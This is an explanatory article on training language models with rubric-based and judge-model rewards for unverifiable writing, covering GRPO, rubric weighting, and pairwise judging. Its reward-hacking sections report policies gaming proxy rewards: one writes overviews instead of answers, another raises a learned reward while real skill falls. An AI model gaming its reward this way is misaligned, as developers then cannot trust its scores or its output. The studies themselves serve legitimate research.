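# Rubric and judge-model rewards for training language models on writing that cannot be automatically verified

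## How can a model be trained on writing that no program can check?

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring what it does. The model being trained, called the policy, produces an answer, a scorer gives that answer a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make highly rewarded answers more likely. This method has improved models a great deal at mathematics and programming, where a short program can supply the reward. Essays, advice and philosophical arguments are harder because no program can tell a good one from a bad one, so developers have turned to other language models for the score. Showing that training on such a score produces better arguments takes more evidence than showing that the score tracks their quality.

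### The training loop, and the checks that feed it

Reinforcement learning comes late in a language model's training, after the model has learned to predict text from a huge corpus and, usually, to imitate example answers. At each step, the developer draws a batch of prompts, the policy writes answers, the scorer rewards them, and the algorithm slightly changes the policy's weights. The next step uses the changed policy, so each step produces new answers to score. For *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained one model for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question. The total was over five million answers, far too many for people to score.

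The scorer therefore has to be automatic, which is easy to arrange in mathematics. DeepSeek told the model to put its final answer in a box, and a program compared the contents with the known solution. For code, a compiler ran the model's program against test cases. Training on these checks raised the model's accuracy on AIME, an American competition for school students, from 15.6% to 77.9%. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the phrase "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for training on scores that a program computes. It gave the model ten points for a correct answer and none otherwise.

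These checks work because a program can recognise a right answer, and a policy has few ways to produce one without solving the problem. They don't prevent every failure, though. In the *Tulu 3* experiments, policies that drifted further from their starting point typically did worse on average across a wider set of benchmarks, even though a program scored their answers during training.

An essay on whether one may break a promise in order to help a stranger has no final answer that a program can usefully check. Checking for the conclusion "yes" wouldn't be enough, because many terrible essays also conclude "yes". A program can confirm that the essay has 500 words or avoids a forbidden phrase, and about half of the training prompts in *Tulu 3* carried constraints of roughly this sort. But it can't confirm that the premises support the conclusion. Counting the words that the essay shares with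 a reference answer doesn't help much either. Wolfe notes in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* that such measures tend to correlate poorly with human preferences, since a text can differ from the reference answer and still be good.

*DeepSeek-R1* reports that dependable reward models are difficult to build for tasks such as writing. DeepSeek did train on scores from learned models for general prompts, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final stage, because longer training on those scores risked making the policy worse.

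When no program can check a piece of writing, a judge usually grades it instead. The judge is a language model that grades another model's output. In pointwise judging, it sees one answer and gives it a score, say from 1 to 10. In pairwise judging, it sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Wolfe observes that a pointwise judge may give most answers the same middling score, while a pairwise judge may favour whichever answer comes first. To guard against the latter, DeepSeek had a model compare each pair four times with the order randomised. Pairwise verdicts also have to be turned into a number before they can be used in training, such as the share of comparisons that an essay wins.

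### One training step with four essays

Many of the experiments on judge-based rewards use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The older standard algorithm, PPO, trains a second network, often about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO does without that network. It samples several answers to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the expectation. Each answer then receives an advantage:

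$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, and $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Suppose the policy writes four essays on the promise question, and a pointwise judge scores them 0.8, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.5. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.21. The last two columns of the table show what happens if the judge also favors ornate prose and adds 0.4 to essay C's score only because it is ornate.

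| Essay | Score | Advantage | Score with style bonus | Advantage with style bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | +0.94 | 0.8 | +0.82 |
| B | 0.8 | +0.94 | 0.8 | +0.82 |
| C | 0.3 | −1.41 | 0.7 | 0 |
| D | 0.5 | −0.47 | 0.5 | −1.63 |

The algorithm applies an essay's advantage to every token (word or fragment of a word) in it. Tokens in A and B become more likely in that context, and tokens in C and D less likely. GRPO cannot identify which sentence of essay C was the bad one, so it relies on thousands of such comparisons to separate good sentences from bad. To keep each change small, it caps how much a single update can gain from shifting a token's probability and penalizes moving away from a reference copy of the policy.

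Only score differences within the group affect the advantages. If the judge is too generous and adds 0.1 to all four scores, the mean also rises by 0.1 and every advantage stays the same. A uniformly harsh or lenient judge therefore does no harm, at least until scores cluster at the top or bottom of the scale. If every essay gets the same score, all the advantages are zero and, as *RePO* (2025) points out, that prompt provides no training signal.

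A judge's preference for one style is different because it changes the ranking. C is still the worst of the four essays, but with the bonus, the update no longer makes it less likely. Only D is penalized, even though it is better than C. Over many prompts, this moves the policy towards ornate prose. A small, infrequent error can still cause this drift if it is consistently in the same direction.

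Dividing by the standard deviation inflates advantages when the scores in a group are nearly identical, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes. If three essays score 0.80 and one scores 0.79, the standard deviation is about 0.004, and the last essay gets an advantage of −1.73. That is a harsher penalty than essay C received for a score of 0.3, and the difference may well be noise in the judge's scores. *What Broke & Why* also reports that GRPO's way of averaging over tokens dilutes the penalty for a long bad answer, so some of the pull towards length comes from the algorithm rather than from any judge. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposed a variant that drops both the division and the length averaging. However, according to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this variant gives less weight to hard questions that only a few answers got right, which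 are arguably the most useful for training.

### From human preferences to rubrics

Developers trained models on unverifiable answers before they used verifiable rewards. Christiano and colleagues published reinforcement learning from human feedback in 2017, and Ouyang and colleagues applied it to instruction-following in 2022. In this method, people compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. Developers then train a reward model, a language model modified to output a single number, to predict those choices, and use its predictions as the reward for the model being trained. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) calls this the dominant approach to aligning language models with human preferences. Its weakness is that a single number doesn't show why an answer received its score. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025)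 notes that reward models tend to rely on superficial features such as length and formatting, and that they need many comparisons.

Constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2022, replaced part of the human labelling with written principles that a model applies to answers. The developer can revise these principles without collecting new comparisons. But they are the same for every prompt, and "be helpful and honest" gives little guidance on what an essay about promises should contain. Researchers then wrote criteria for each prompt, at first mostly for testing. For the benchmark HealthBench (2025), physicians wrote separate criteria for each of 5,000 medical conversations. Gunjal and colleagues then used prompt-specific criteria as the reward. Such a list of weighted criteria is called a rubric, and the judge model's verdicts on the criteria are combined into one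 score. On this view, an exact-match check in mathematics is a rubric with a single criterion that a program can apply.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the reward without improving the quality its designers wanted to measure, or while making that quality worse. For example, when DeepSeek trained a policy against its learned model of helpfulness, the reward kept rising while the policy's results on Codeforces, a programming competition site, fell.

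Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the early careful measurement. Asking people to score every stage of training would have cost too much, so they let a large reward model stand in for people and called its scores "gold". It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. From these labels they trained smaller reward models, the proxies, and then optimised policies against the proxies while watching the gold score. The gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the proxy score went on climbing. For reinforcement learning the curve fitted

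$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $R$ is the gold score relative to the starting policy and $d$ measures how far the policy has moved from that start (the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions). The constant $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ the later damage. A little calculus puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and the gold score is back to zero at $e$ times that distance. So if the curve holds that far out, a policy that travels about 2.7 times too far ends up no better than if nobody had trained it. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, which moves the peak further out. They didn't remove it.

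If longer answers were always better in the proxy's training data, for example, the proxy treats length as quality. This is harmless until the policy starts writing answers longer than any in that data. The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, with GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as the range in which true reward strictly falls as proxy reward rises. Reward hacking, as defined above, is broader because it also includes cases where a policy's reward rises while the quality of its essays stays the same.

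Gao et al. acknowledge an important gap in their experiment. Their gold standard was itself a model trained on human choices, and people sometimes choose an answer that only appears to be what they want. This hardly matters for arithmetic, but it could be most of the problem for a philosophical essay, where a fluent bad argument can pass for a good one.

### Three questions to keep apart

A rubric makes the proxy easier to read, but it is still a proxy, as Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) stress in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose the rubric for the promise essay includes the criterion "answers the strongest objection to its thesis".

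- **Are the criteria right?** Perhaps not. An essay that makes one good new point and answers no objections might be the better piece of philosophy.
- **Does the judge apply them correctly?** It might give credit to an essay that names an objection and then changes the subject.
- **Does training against them improve the writing?** A policy could learn to add a competent paragraph of objection and reply to every essay, satisfy the criterion on any fair reading, and argue no better than before.

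Mahmoud and colleagues found a way to separate faults in the judge from faults in the rubric. They compared the training judge, whose scores the policy trains on, with a panel of three stronger judges used only for evaluation. If the training judge marks a criterion as met and the whole panel disagrees, the training judge is probably at fault. If strong judges prefer the trained policy when given the rubric, but prefer the model from before training when not given it, the rubric is suspect. Their medical and science experiments showed both kinds of fault, and a better training judge reduced only the judge faults.

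A judge model may rank essays well until a policy is trained to maximise its scores. Gao and colleagues' proxies were useful guides near the starting policy but became misleading as training moved the policy away from it. A judge's high marks on a test of recognising good arguments therefore can't show how well a policy will write after a thousand steps of training on that judge's scores, so whether the writing improves has to be checked separately.

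## How does a rubric become a reward?

GRPO needs one number for each answer, but a rubric produces a list of verdicts. To turn that list into a number, a developer has to decide who writes the criteria, how much each one counts and how the verdicts combine. Gunjal and colleagues made all of these choices in *Rubrics as Rewards*, first posted in July 2025, so their method is worth following step by step. The figures below come from the revised paper, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026.

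### Writing the criteria and marking an answer

"Rubrics as Rewards" uses about 20,000 medical prompts and a similar number in science, each with a reference answer. A language model (GPT-4o for medicine, o3-mini for science) read each question with its reference answer and wrote a rubric. The instructions allowed 7 to 20 criteria, but the rubrics averaged only 7.5. Each criterion had to include enough information for a grader who knew no medicine to apply it without looking anything up.

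Each criterion also carried one of four labels. The table shows them for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with severe acidosis should receive over four hours.

| Label | What it covers | Example | Weight in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essential | Facts and safety checks without which the answer is invalid | Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | 1.0 |
| Important | Key reasoning and completeness | Explains why doctors correct only part of the deficit at first | 0.7 |
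| Optional | Useful extras | Notes that the base deficit indicates severe acidosis | 0.3 |
| Pitfall | Common mistakes | Does not mention the risks of correcting too fast | 0.9 |

The judge, GPT-4o-mini, can use such a rubric in two ways. In the first, explicit aggregation, it answers yes or no for each criterion, and the reward is the total weight of the satisfied criteria divided by the total weight of all the criteria. An answer that satisfies them all scores 1, whether its rubric has 7 criteria or 20.

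In implicit aggregation, the judge combines the criteria itself. It reads the whole rubric, including the labels, and gives the answer a single mark from 1 to 10, which the training code rescales to between 0 and 1. This avoids having to choose weights, but it hides how the judge traded one criterion against another. It can also produce halo effects, where a good impression on one criterion raises the marks on the others. To limit these, *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source grading framework, sends each criterion to the judge in a separate call.

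Pitfall criteria can reward the mistakes they are meant to penalize. Their weight in training is positive, so each one has to describe the absence of a mistake ("avoids misinformation"). Gunjal and colleagues state that theirs do, but their instructions to the rubric-writing model ask for sentences that begin "Does not mention" or "Recommends", and the bicarbonate pitfall describes the mistake itself. A judge that applied it literally would mark it as met by an answer with no warning, and that answer would gain 0.9.

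### Marking an essay out of ten

Mahmoud and colleagues use a formula that lets a criterion describe a fault directly:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds and 0 if not. A criterion that describes a fault has a negative weight, and an answer that avoids the fault earns the absolute value of that weight. The score always lies between 0 and 1. A training method in *RuACT* (2026) still uses this convention of flipping the verdicts on negative criteria.

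Suppose that the rubric for the promise essay has four criteria:

- +3: states a thesis
- +3: reconstructs the opposing argument
- +2: answers the strongest objection
- −2: misattributes a view

The absolute values of the weights add up to 10. HealthBench scores answers a little differently. It subtracts the penalties, divides by the positive weights alone (here 8), and raises any negative result to zero (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025). Rao and Callison-Burch do the same for rubrics of this kind. The table gives both scores for five essays.

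| Essay | Normalised score | HealthBench-style score |
|---|---|---|
| Does everything right | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Omits the answer to the objection | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| Answers it, but misattributes a view | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| Does nothing on the list | 0.2 | 0 |
| Does nothing except misattribute a view | 0 | 0 |

The second and third essays tie under both formulas, so GRPO gives them the same advantage. A philosopher would hardly grade them equally. The second is incomplete, while the third might attribute to Kant the view that a promise binds only when keeping it does more good than breaking it, and then refute that view. If so, its answer to the objection addresses a position Kant didn't hold, and the two points it earned for answering are worth very little. A weighted sum can't account for this, because each criterion adds the same amount regardless of the verdicts on the others.

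Changing the weights only moves the problem to another pair of essays. If misattribution loses 3 points instead of 2, the essay that omits the answer scores 9/11 and the misattributing one scores 8/11. That order seems better, but the misattributing essay now ties with one that has no thesis and gets everything else right.

Under GRPO, the choice between the two formulas matters only when an essay's penalties outweigh its positive points. Let $S$ be the sum of the weights of all criteria that hold, penalties included, and let $W_+$ and $W_-$ be the total sizes of the positive and negative weights. The normalised score is $(S + W_-)/(W_+ + W_-)$, and the HealthBench-style score is $S/W_+$. Both are linear functions of $S$, so they give exactly the same advantages after GRPO's normalisation. But when $S$ falls below zero, as in the last row, the HealthBench-style score is clipped to zero. A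 very weak essay then gets the same score whether or not it also misrepresents somebody, so the policy gets no signal against doing so.

### A criterion's weight is not its influence

Some judges return a graded score for each criterion instead of a yes or no, usually based on the probability the model assigns to the word "Yes". Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, point out that a criterion's influence then depends on how sharply the judge separates answers that meet it from answers that don't. They define a criterion's gain as the difference between the average scores of these two groups of answers. The criterion's influence on the expected reward is its weight times its gain.

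Suppose that a rubric gives a weight of 3 to stating a thesis and 2 to answering the strongest objection. On the thesis criterion, the judge gives an average of 0.95 to essays that meet it and 0.05 to essays that don't. On the objection criterion, where its scores are much less certain, the averages are 0.6 and 0.4. Meeting the thesis criterion then adds an average of 2.7 to the weighted total (3 × 0.9), and meeting the objection criterion adds 0.4 (2 × 0.2). The thesis criterion therefore counts nearly seven times as much as the objection criterion, although its weight is only one and a half times as large.

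This case is made up, but the pattern is plausible for argumentative writing. Rao and Callison-Burch had two judge models grade reports on AI research questions, and the judges disagreed on 28% of the criteria about critical analysis, compared with 14–15% of those about enumeration and depth.

Rescaling every criterion to the same gain made the rankings worse when Fan and colleagues tried it, even though they used true labels, which a developer wouldn't normally have. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the share of answer groups in the correct order, where answers satisfying more criteria rank higher, fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. Dividing by a small gain also magnifies the noise in that criterion. Yes-or-no verdicts did much worse than graded scores, with 31.4% of groups in the correct order, largely because they produce so many ties. Capping how much any one criterion can contribute to the score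 difference between two answers did help.

### What training on rubrics achieved

The main *Rubrics as Rewards* experiments trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, for 300 steps with 16 answers per prompt. Gunjal and colleagues compared the rubric rewards with two simpler rewards from the same judge, both marks from 1 to 10. The first was for the answer on its own, and the second was for how well it compared with the reference answer.

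Implicit aggregation did best overall. Compared with the plain mark, it raised scores by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. It also beat the comparison with a reference answer, by a smaller margin. A fixed list of four generic criteria, such as being concise and factually correct, did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

The GPQA gain is smaller but arguably more convincing, because GPQA's multiple-choice questions have known answers. GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training reward and graded the HealthBench answers, so part of the HealthBench gain could come from learning what GPT-4o-mini scores highly.

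A smaller experiment used 3,500 HealthBench prompts for training and 1,000 for testing, allowing a comparison between model-written and physician-written rubrics.

| Reward in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Plain mark from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Mark from 1 to 10 against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric from a model that saw no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric from physicians | 34.8% |
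| Rubric from a model that saw the reference answer | 35.9% |

A rubric without a reference answer adds 8.1 points to the plain mark, and a reference answer without a rubric adds 7.8. The paper describes even its weakest rubric method as significantly better than marking against a reference, but the difference here is only 0.3 points. The 32.0% row is probably the most relevant to philosophy, since the promise question has no agreed reference answer.

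The labels and weights mattered little. In a further comparison, a policy trained with the full rubrics scored 37.2%. Removing the pitfalls did not change the score, and removing the category labels raised it to 38.8%, although a difference that small may be noise. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that the pitfalls were ineffective because it's hard to anticipate a model's typical mistakes. The confused phrasing could be another reason.

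Rubrics also helped some weak judges. The policy trained with a seven-billion-parameter judge scored 26.7% when the judge used rubrics and 22.0% when it gave plain marks. With a 14-billion-parameter judge from the same family, rubrics made almost no difference (25.0% against 24.9%). In a separate test without training, the rubric made judges of every size better at picking a physician-approved answer over a damaged copy. A model had made each copy worse on purpose, for instance by removing a safety warning, so this task was easier than telling a sound argument from a fluent bad one.

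Two smaller demonstrations come closer to ordinary writing and reasoning. Rao and Callison-Burch trained a four-billion-parameter model on about 320 instructions with expert-written criteria. Its rubric score rose from 0.756 to 0.795 at the best of ten checkpoints, but they chose that checkpoint using the same prompts they used to measure the gain. When they generated new answers and had a different judge grade them, the gain was 0.023, which could easily be chance. Answers at that checkpoint were a third shorter than before training. Style, phrasing and format improved most, while some criteria about content and facts were still unmet.

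Scale AI, the company behind *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a model of the same size to analyse court cases, using 51 cases and a rubric that covered the statute, the core argument and the outcome. Its accuracy on outcomes rose from 71.79% to 79.49%, compared with 76.92% for GPT-4.1 without extra training. The company says the test set had 41 cases, but these percentages match 28, 31 and 30 correct answers out of 39. If there were 39, the trained model beat GPT-4.1 by one case. Accuracy on outcomes also doesn't measure how well a model argues, because it can name the winning side and still argue poorly.

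### The parallel result with checklists

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), released in the same month as *Rubrics as Rewards*, describes a similar method for training models to follow instructions. The researchers took 130,000 instructions from real chatbot conversations. For each instruction, models of different sizes wrote answers of varying quality, and a larger model listed the ways an answer could fail. Each item on the resulting checklist is a yes-or-no question with an importance weight from 0 to 100.

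A judge then scored two answers to each instruction on every item, also from 0 to 100. The researchers averaged 25 scores for each item to reduce noise, and where a program could check the item (say, whether the text contains a certain word), they included its result in the average. The answer with the higher weighted average over all items counted as the better one.

The training used direct preference optimisation (DPO) rather than GRPO. DPO makes the better answer in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. All the pairs came from the policy before training, so the judge never scored anything the policy wrote later. That limits how far a policy can learn to exploit the judge, but it didn't rule out gaming. In early runs the policy sometimes wrote a high-level overview of an answer instead of the answer. The researchers then added an item to every checklist, with the maximum weight,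 that required the answer to address the request directly and without off-topic material.

Starting from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, training with checklist rewards was the only method tested that improved all five benchmarks. On InFoBench, which tests detailed instructions, it raised the score from 78.1 to 84.1, while training with the same judge but no checklist lowered it to 76.1. The paper's title is a bit too strong, though, because the model trained with Skywork, a leading reward model, scored higher on both benchmarks of general conversation, by a wide margin on AlpacaEval (44.8 against 36.2). The checklists did better on instructions with many constraints.

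Skywork was also better at recognising the preferred answer in a pair, with 89.9% accuracy on RewardBench's hard chat questions against 80.7% for the checklist scores. But training on Skywork's scores made the policy worse at FollowBench, another test of following constraints, while training on the checklist scores made it better. So a scorer that is better at recognising good answers isn't always better to train on.

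### Who should write the rubric?

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) divides rubrics into those written by experts, by language models, and by the two together. Using experts is expensive because a benchmark can need many criteria. Physicians wrote about 48,000 for HealthBench, and ResearcherBench, a benchmark of AI research questions, needed 931 for 65 questions. In the *Rubrics as Rewards* experiment, the physicians' rubrics did slightly worse than a language model's, but the model had reference answers to work from, so the comparison doesn't show that experts are unnecessary. In philosophy, the experts would also have to agree on what to reward.

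*RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is the largest automated effort among these, a collection of about 110,000 questions with rubrics built in three stages. First, several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, draft criteria from the question, a sample answer and a set of general principles. A model then merges the drafts and removes duplicates. Finally, a model examines two of the highest-scoring answers and adds criteria for what makes an excellent answer exceptional. Rubrics for writing and medicine average more than 30 criteria. They are hard to satisfy, and even Qwen3-235B, a much larger model than the ones trained in the paper, scores only about 0.6.

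Li and colleagues rewrote the rubrics for the *Rubrics as Rewards* medical questions. Training on the new rubrics gave a HealthBench score of 62.1, compared with 47.7 for the original rubrics. Their best 14-billion-parameter model reached 69.3, above GPT-5's 67.2. Most of the benefit seems to come from having a strong model write the rubrics, since rubrics that GPT-5.1 wrote in a single step already gave 60.9, compared with 66.2 for all three stages together.

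In creative writing, most of the improvement came from imitation. Before reinforcement learning, Li and colleagues trained the model to imitate GPT-5.1 answers that scored well on the rubrics. This raised its score on CreateWriting-V3 from 36.0 to 66.9, and reinforcement learning then added 3.5 points.

They also left out negative criteria. The model scored 63.2 on HealthBench when trained with penalties and 66.2 without them, a difference they attribute to the grader's low accuracy on negative criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues' formula allows negative weights, but every weight in their data was positive because they took their rubrics from this collection.

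This may be a sensible trade-off in medicine, but it would be a bad one for the promise essay, because misattribution is the rubric's only negative criterion. Without that criterion, the essay that misattributes a view gets full marks, while the essay that omits the answer scores 6 out of 8. A developer could rephrase the criterion as "represents every view accurately", but the judge would still have to find the error.

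### Rubrics learned from preferences

Developers can also learn a rubric from data. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes ARGO, a method that OpenAI uses to work out what a reward model has learned to prefer. One model proposes rubrics, and a judge uses each rubric to compare pairs of answers. A rubric scores higher when the judge's preferences match the reward model's more closely. Reinforcement learning then trains the rubric-writing model to produce higher-scoring rubrics.

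Sodhi and colleagues fitted rubrics to a reward model trained on the choices of ordinary chat users, and the rubrics agreed with the reward model on about 76% of new pairs. Rubrics fitted directly to the users' choices were only about 64% accurate, probably because individual choices are noisy.

One of the best rubrics for ordinary users ranks concrete deliverables above accuracy, and describes them as highly valued even with minor inaccuracies. According to this rubric, the reward model also seems to score answers higher when they accept the user's premise, and may penalise abstract explanations without examples or deliverables. Much philosophy questions premises in the abstract, so training a policy on these preferences would push it to write less philosophy. Rubrics for a second group, experts who knew OpenAI's policies well, put more weight on accuracy and directness.

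The form of the rubrics also changed during training. Early rubrics for the expert group contained many "gates", rules that cap the total score if an answer has a particular fault. Gates are the natural fix for the misattribution problem because they stop an essay's strengths from offsetting a serious fault. But they were easy to misapply. Later rubrics mostly dropped gates and explicit weights and left the judge to form an overall view, and agreement with the reward model went up.

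This fits the finding in *Rubrics as Rewards* that implicit aggregation works best, but it's weaker evidence than it looks because ARGO measures how well a rubric reproduces a reward model's preferences, and a judge's overall impression may share that model's biases. Sodhi and colleagues also leave open whether deleting an unwanted preference from a learned rubric and training on the edited version would produce a policy without the unwanted behaviour.

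## How do pairwise judges and critique models supply a reward?

Many projects that train models to write have the judge compare essays in pairs instead of scoring each one against a rubric. The usual reason, given by Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) in *Writing-Zero*, is that the quality of creative writing is relative, so a judge can pick the better of two texts more reliably than it can score either one. Comparisons also break ties. In the earlier example, the promise essays A and B both scored 0.8, so training treated them as equally good, but a judge that reads them side by side will usually prefer one. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) calls pairwise comparison the de facto standard for training on AI feedback and lists Kimi K2 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 among the models that use it.

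### Turning verdicts into numbers

The simplest reward to compute from verdicts on pairs is an essay's win rate within its group of $N$ essays, meaning the share of the others that it beats:

$$\text{win rate}_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \mathbb{1}[\,i \text{ beats } j\,]$$

*ArenaRL* (2026) gives this formula for training agents on open-ended tasks, and *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) uses it as a baseline for long-form writing. Suppose the judge prefers A to B, both to D, and all three to C.

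| Essay | Pointwise score | Advantage | Win rate | Advantage from win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | +0.94 | 1 | +1.34 |
| B | 0.8 | +0.94 | 2/3 | +0.45 |
| C | 0.3 | −1.41 | 0 | −1.34 |
| D | 0.5 | −0.47 | 1/3 | −0.45 |

A and B now get different advantages, but the advantages depend only on the order of the essays. Any four essays that the judge ranks consistently will get these same four numbers, whether they differ a lot or hardly at all.

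The Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of turning match results into ratings, gives each essay a strength $\theta$. It sets the probability that essay $i$ beats essay $j$ at

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \theta_j)}}$$

Two essays of equal strength each have a 50% chance of winning a comparison. A lead of 1 gives the stronger essay a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. The training code finds the strengths that make the judge's verdicts most probable and uses them as rewards. If every pair of essays has been compared equally often, the strengths rank the essays in the same order as their win rates, so the model adds little. It is useful when essays have been compared with different opponents. For example, if essay E wins half its comparisons against essays of strength 1, and essay F wins half against essays of strength −1, both have a win rate of 50%. But their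 strengths are 1 and −1, so the model gives E an 88% chance of beating F. An essay that wins every comparison has no finite best-fitting strength, because a higher one always fits better, so the code also has to penalise or cap extreme values.

*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) gives the same formula for the reward models used in reinforcement learning from human feedback, with the models' scores in place of $\theta$.

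Jia and colleagues use a method that takes less compute. For each prompt, they pick one of the policy's own answers at random as a temporary standard, and the judge compares the rest with it. An answer that beats the standard gets an advantage of +1 and any other gets −1, with no further normalisation. If B is the standard, A gets +1 while C and D get −1. If C is the standard, the other three all get +1. Averaged over all the standards it could be compared with, an answer's advantage is twice its win rate, minus one, so the method gives a noisy estimate of the win rate.

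To limit the noise, Jia and colleagues drop any prompt where the verdicts are too one-sided, which with 16 answers means at least 13 verdicts pointing the same way. Even with a perfectly consistent judge, this filter would drop roughly four prompts in ten, because the standard would be one of the best or worst answers in its group. They also considered using the best answer from an earlier round as the standard, but an improving policy soon surpasses it. Using an essay that someone wrote in advance would have the same weakness and might also penalise new arguments.

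### What comparisons cost

Comparing all pairs among 8 essays takes 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 judgments, or 56 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. Pointwise judging, which scores each essay on its own, takes 8. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the group size. A training step as large as DeepSeek-R1's, with 32 questions and 16 answers to each, would need 7,680 pairwise judgments if the judge saw each pair in both orders, compared with 512 pointwise judgments.

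*ArenaRL* therefore uses the full set of comparisons mainly as a benchmark for tournaments that need fewer. *Reasoning Arena* (2026), which trains models on reasoning problems, compares each new answer with at most three earlier ones: the current best, the current worst and the one in the middle. It uses Bradley-Terry strengths because a raw win rate would depend partly on which opponents an answer faced. Aggarwal and colleagues tried choosing one answer at random as a "pivot" and comparing it with each of the others in both orders, which takes 14 judgments for 8 answers.

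To measure the effect of the extra judgments, they also trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on 1,000 chat prompts, with the same model as the judge. The table gives win rates on the benchmark Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 picked the winners.

| How the judge scored 8 answers | Judgments | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| (before training) | – | 6.4% | 6.9% |
| One at a time | 8 | 5.3% | 12.4% |
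| Each against a random pivot | 14 | 6.3% | 13.9% |
| All pairs, both orders | 56 | 8.5% | 14.7% |
| All groups of three | 56 | 10.1% | 13.1% |

On hard prompts, comparing all pairs of answers clearly beats scoring them one at a time, and scoring them one at a time left the policy no better than before training. On creative writing, the advantage of comparing pairs could be noise, because the error margins are about 1.5 points each way. This evidence is weaker than one might expect, since developers often cite creative writing to justify pairwise comparison.

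The judge sees each pair in both orders to cancel position bias, such as favouring whichever text comes first. When Jia and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare pieces of writing, it scored the first piece higher about 60% of the time, although the better piece came first in exactly half the pairs. If a judge always picks the first essay, showing both orders gives each essay one win, which cancels the bias, but the two judgments provide no information about the essays.

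Training can reduce a judge's position bias. Jia and colleagues' judge favoured the second text after initial tuning on examples from Claude. They then continued training it on pairs that appeared in both orders, and the rate at which it chose each position moved towards 50%.

### When the verdicts form a cycle

A pairwise judge can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Each essay wins one comparison and loses one, so all three tie with a win rate of 1/2 and the policy learns nothing. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model gives the same result, because the three strengths are equal. Jia and colleagues' method does produce a signal from the cycle, but it depends arbitrarily on which essay is the standard. If A is the standard, C is reinforced and B is penalized. If B is the standard, A is reinforced and C is penalized.

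Cycles can come from random mistakes. *Voting with the Graph* treats them this way and proposes measuring a judge's reliability by how often it produces them. *Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese reward models, merges the answers in a cycle and treats them as equally good. If random mistakes are the cause, repeated judgments should help.

But a judge can also produce a cycle without making any mistake. Suppose it prefers whichever essay is better on at least two of three criteria, and the essays rank as follows.

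| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigour | A | B | C |
| Originality | B | C | A |
| Clarity | C | A | B |

Suppose a judge compares essays on rigour, clarity and originality, and prefers whichever essay wins on two of the three. Essay A beats B on rigour and clarity, B beats C on rigour and originality, and C beats A on originality and clarity. These preferences form a cycle, and collecting more judgments will only confirm it. This is Condorcet's paradox, which is usually described in terms of voters. Three philosophers who each cared about one criterion would produce the same cycle by majority vote. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) points out that no reward model can represent such preferences, because giving each essay a single number always implies a ranking.

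One alternative is to train without giving each essay a score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes Nash learning from human feedback, which treats the comparison as a game between two policies and trains towards its equilibrium. Given this cycle, the resulting policy could write a mixture of essays like A, B and C. That seems reasonable when rigour, originality and clarity favour different essays.

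### What Writing-Zero achieved

Jia and colleagues trained their judge and policy from the same 32-billion-parameter model, mostly on Chinese text. They trained the judge on about 10,000 pairs of writing samples. On a held-out set of cultural and creative writing, it picked the preferred text only 57.5% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. A scalar reward model, which outputs a score without written reasoning, reached 64.7% after training on 200,000 pairs.

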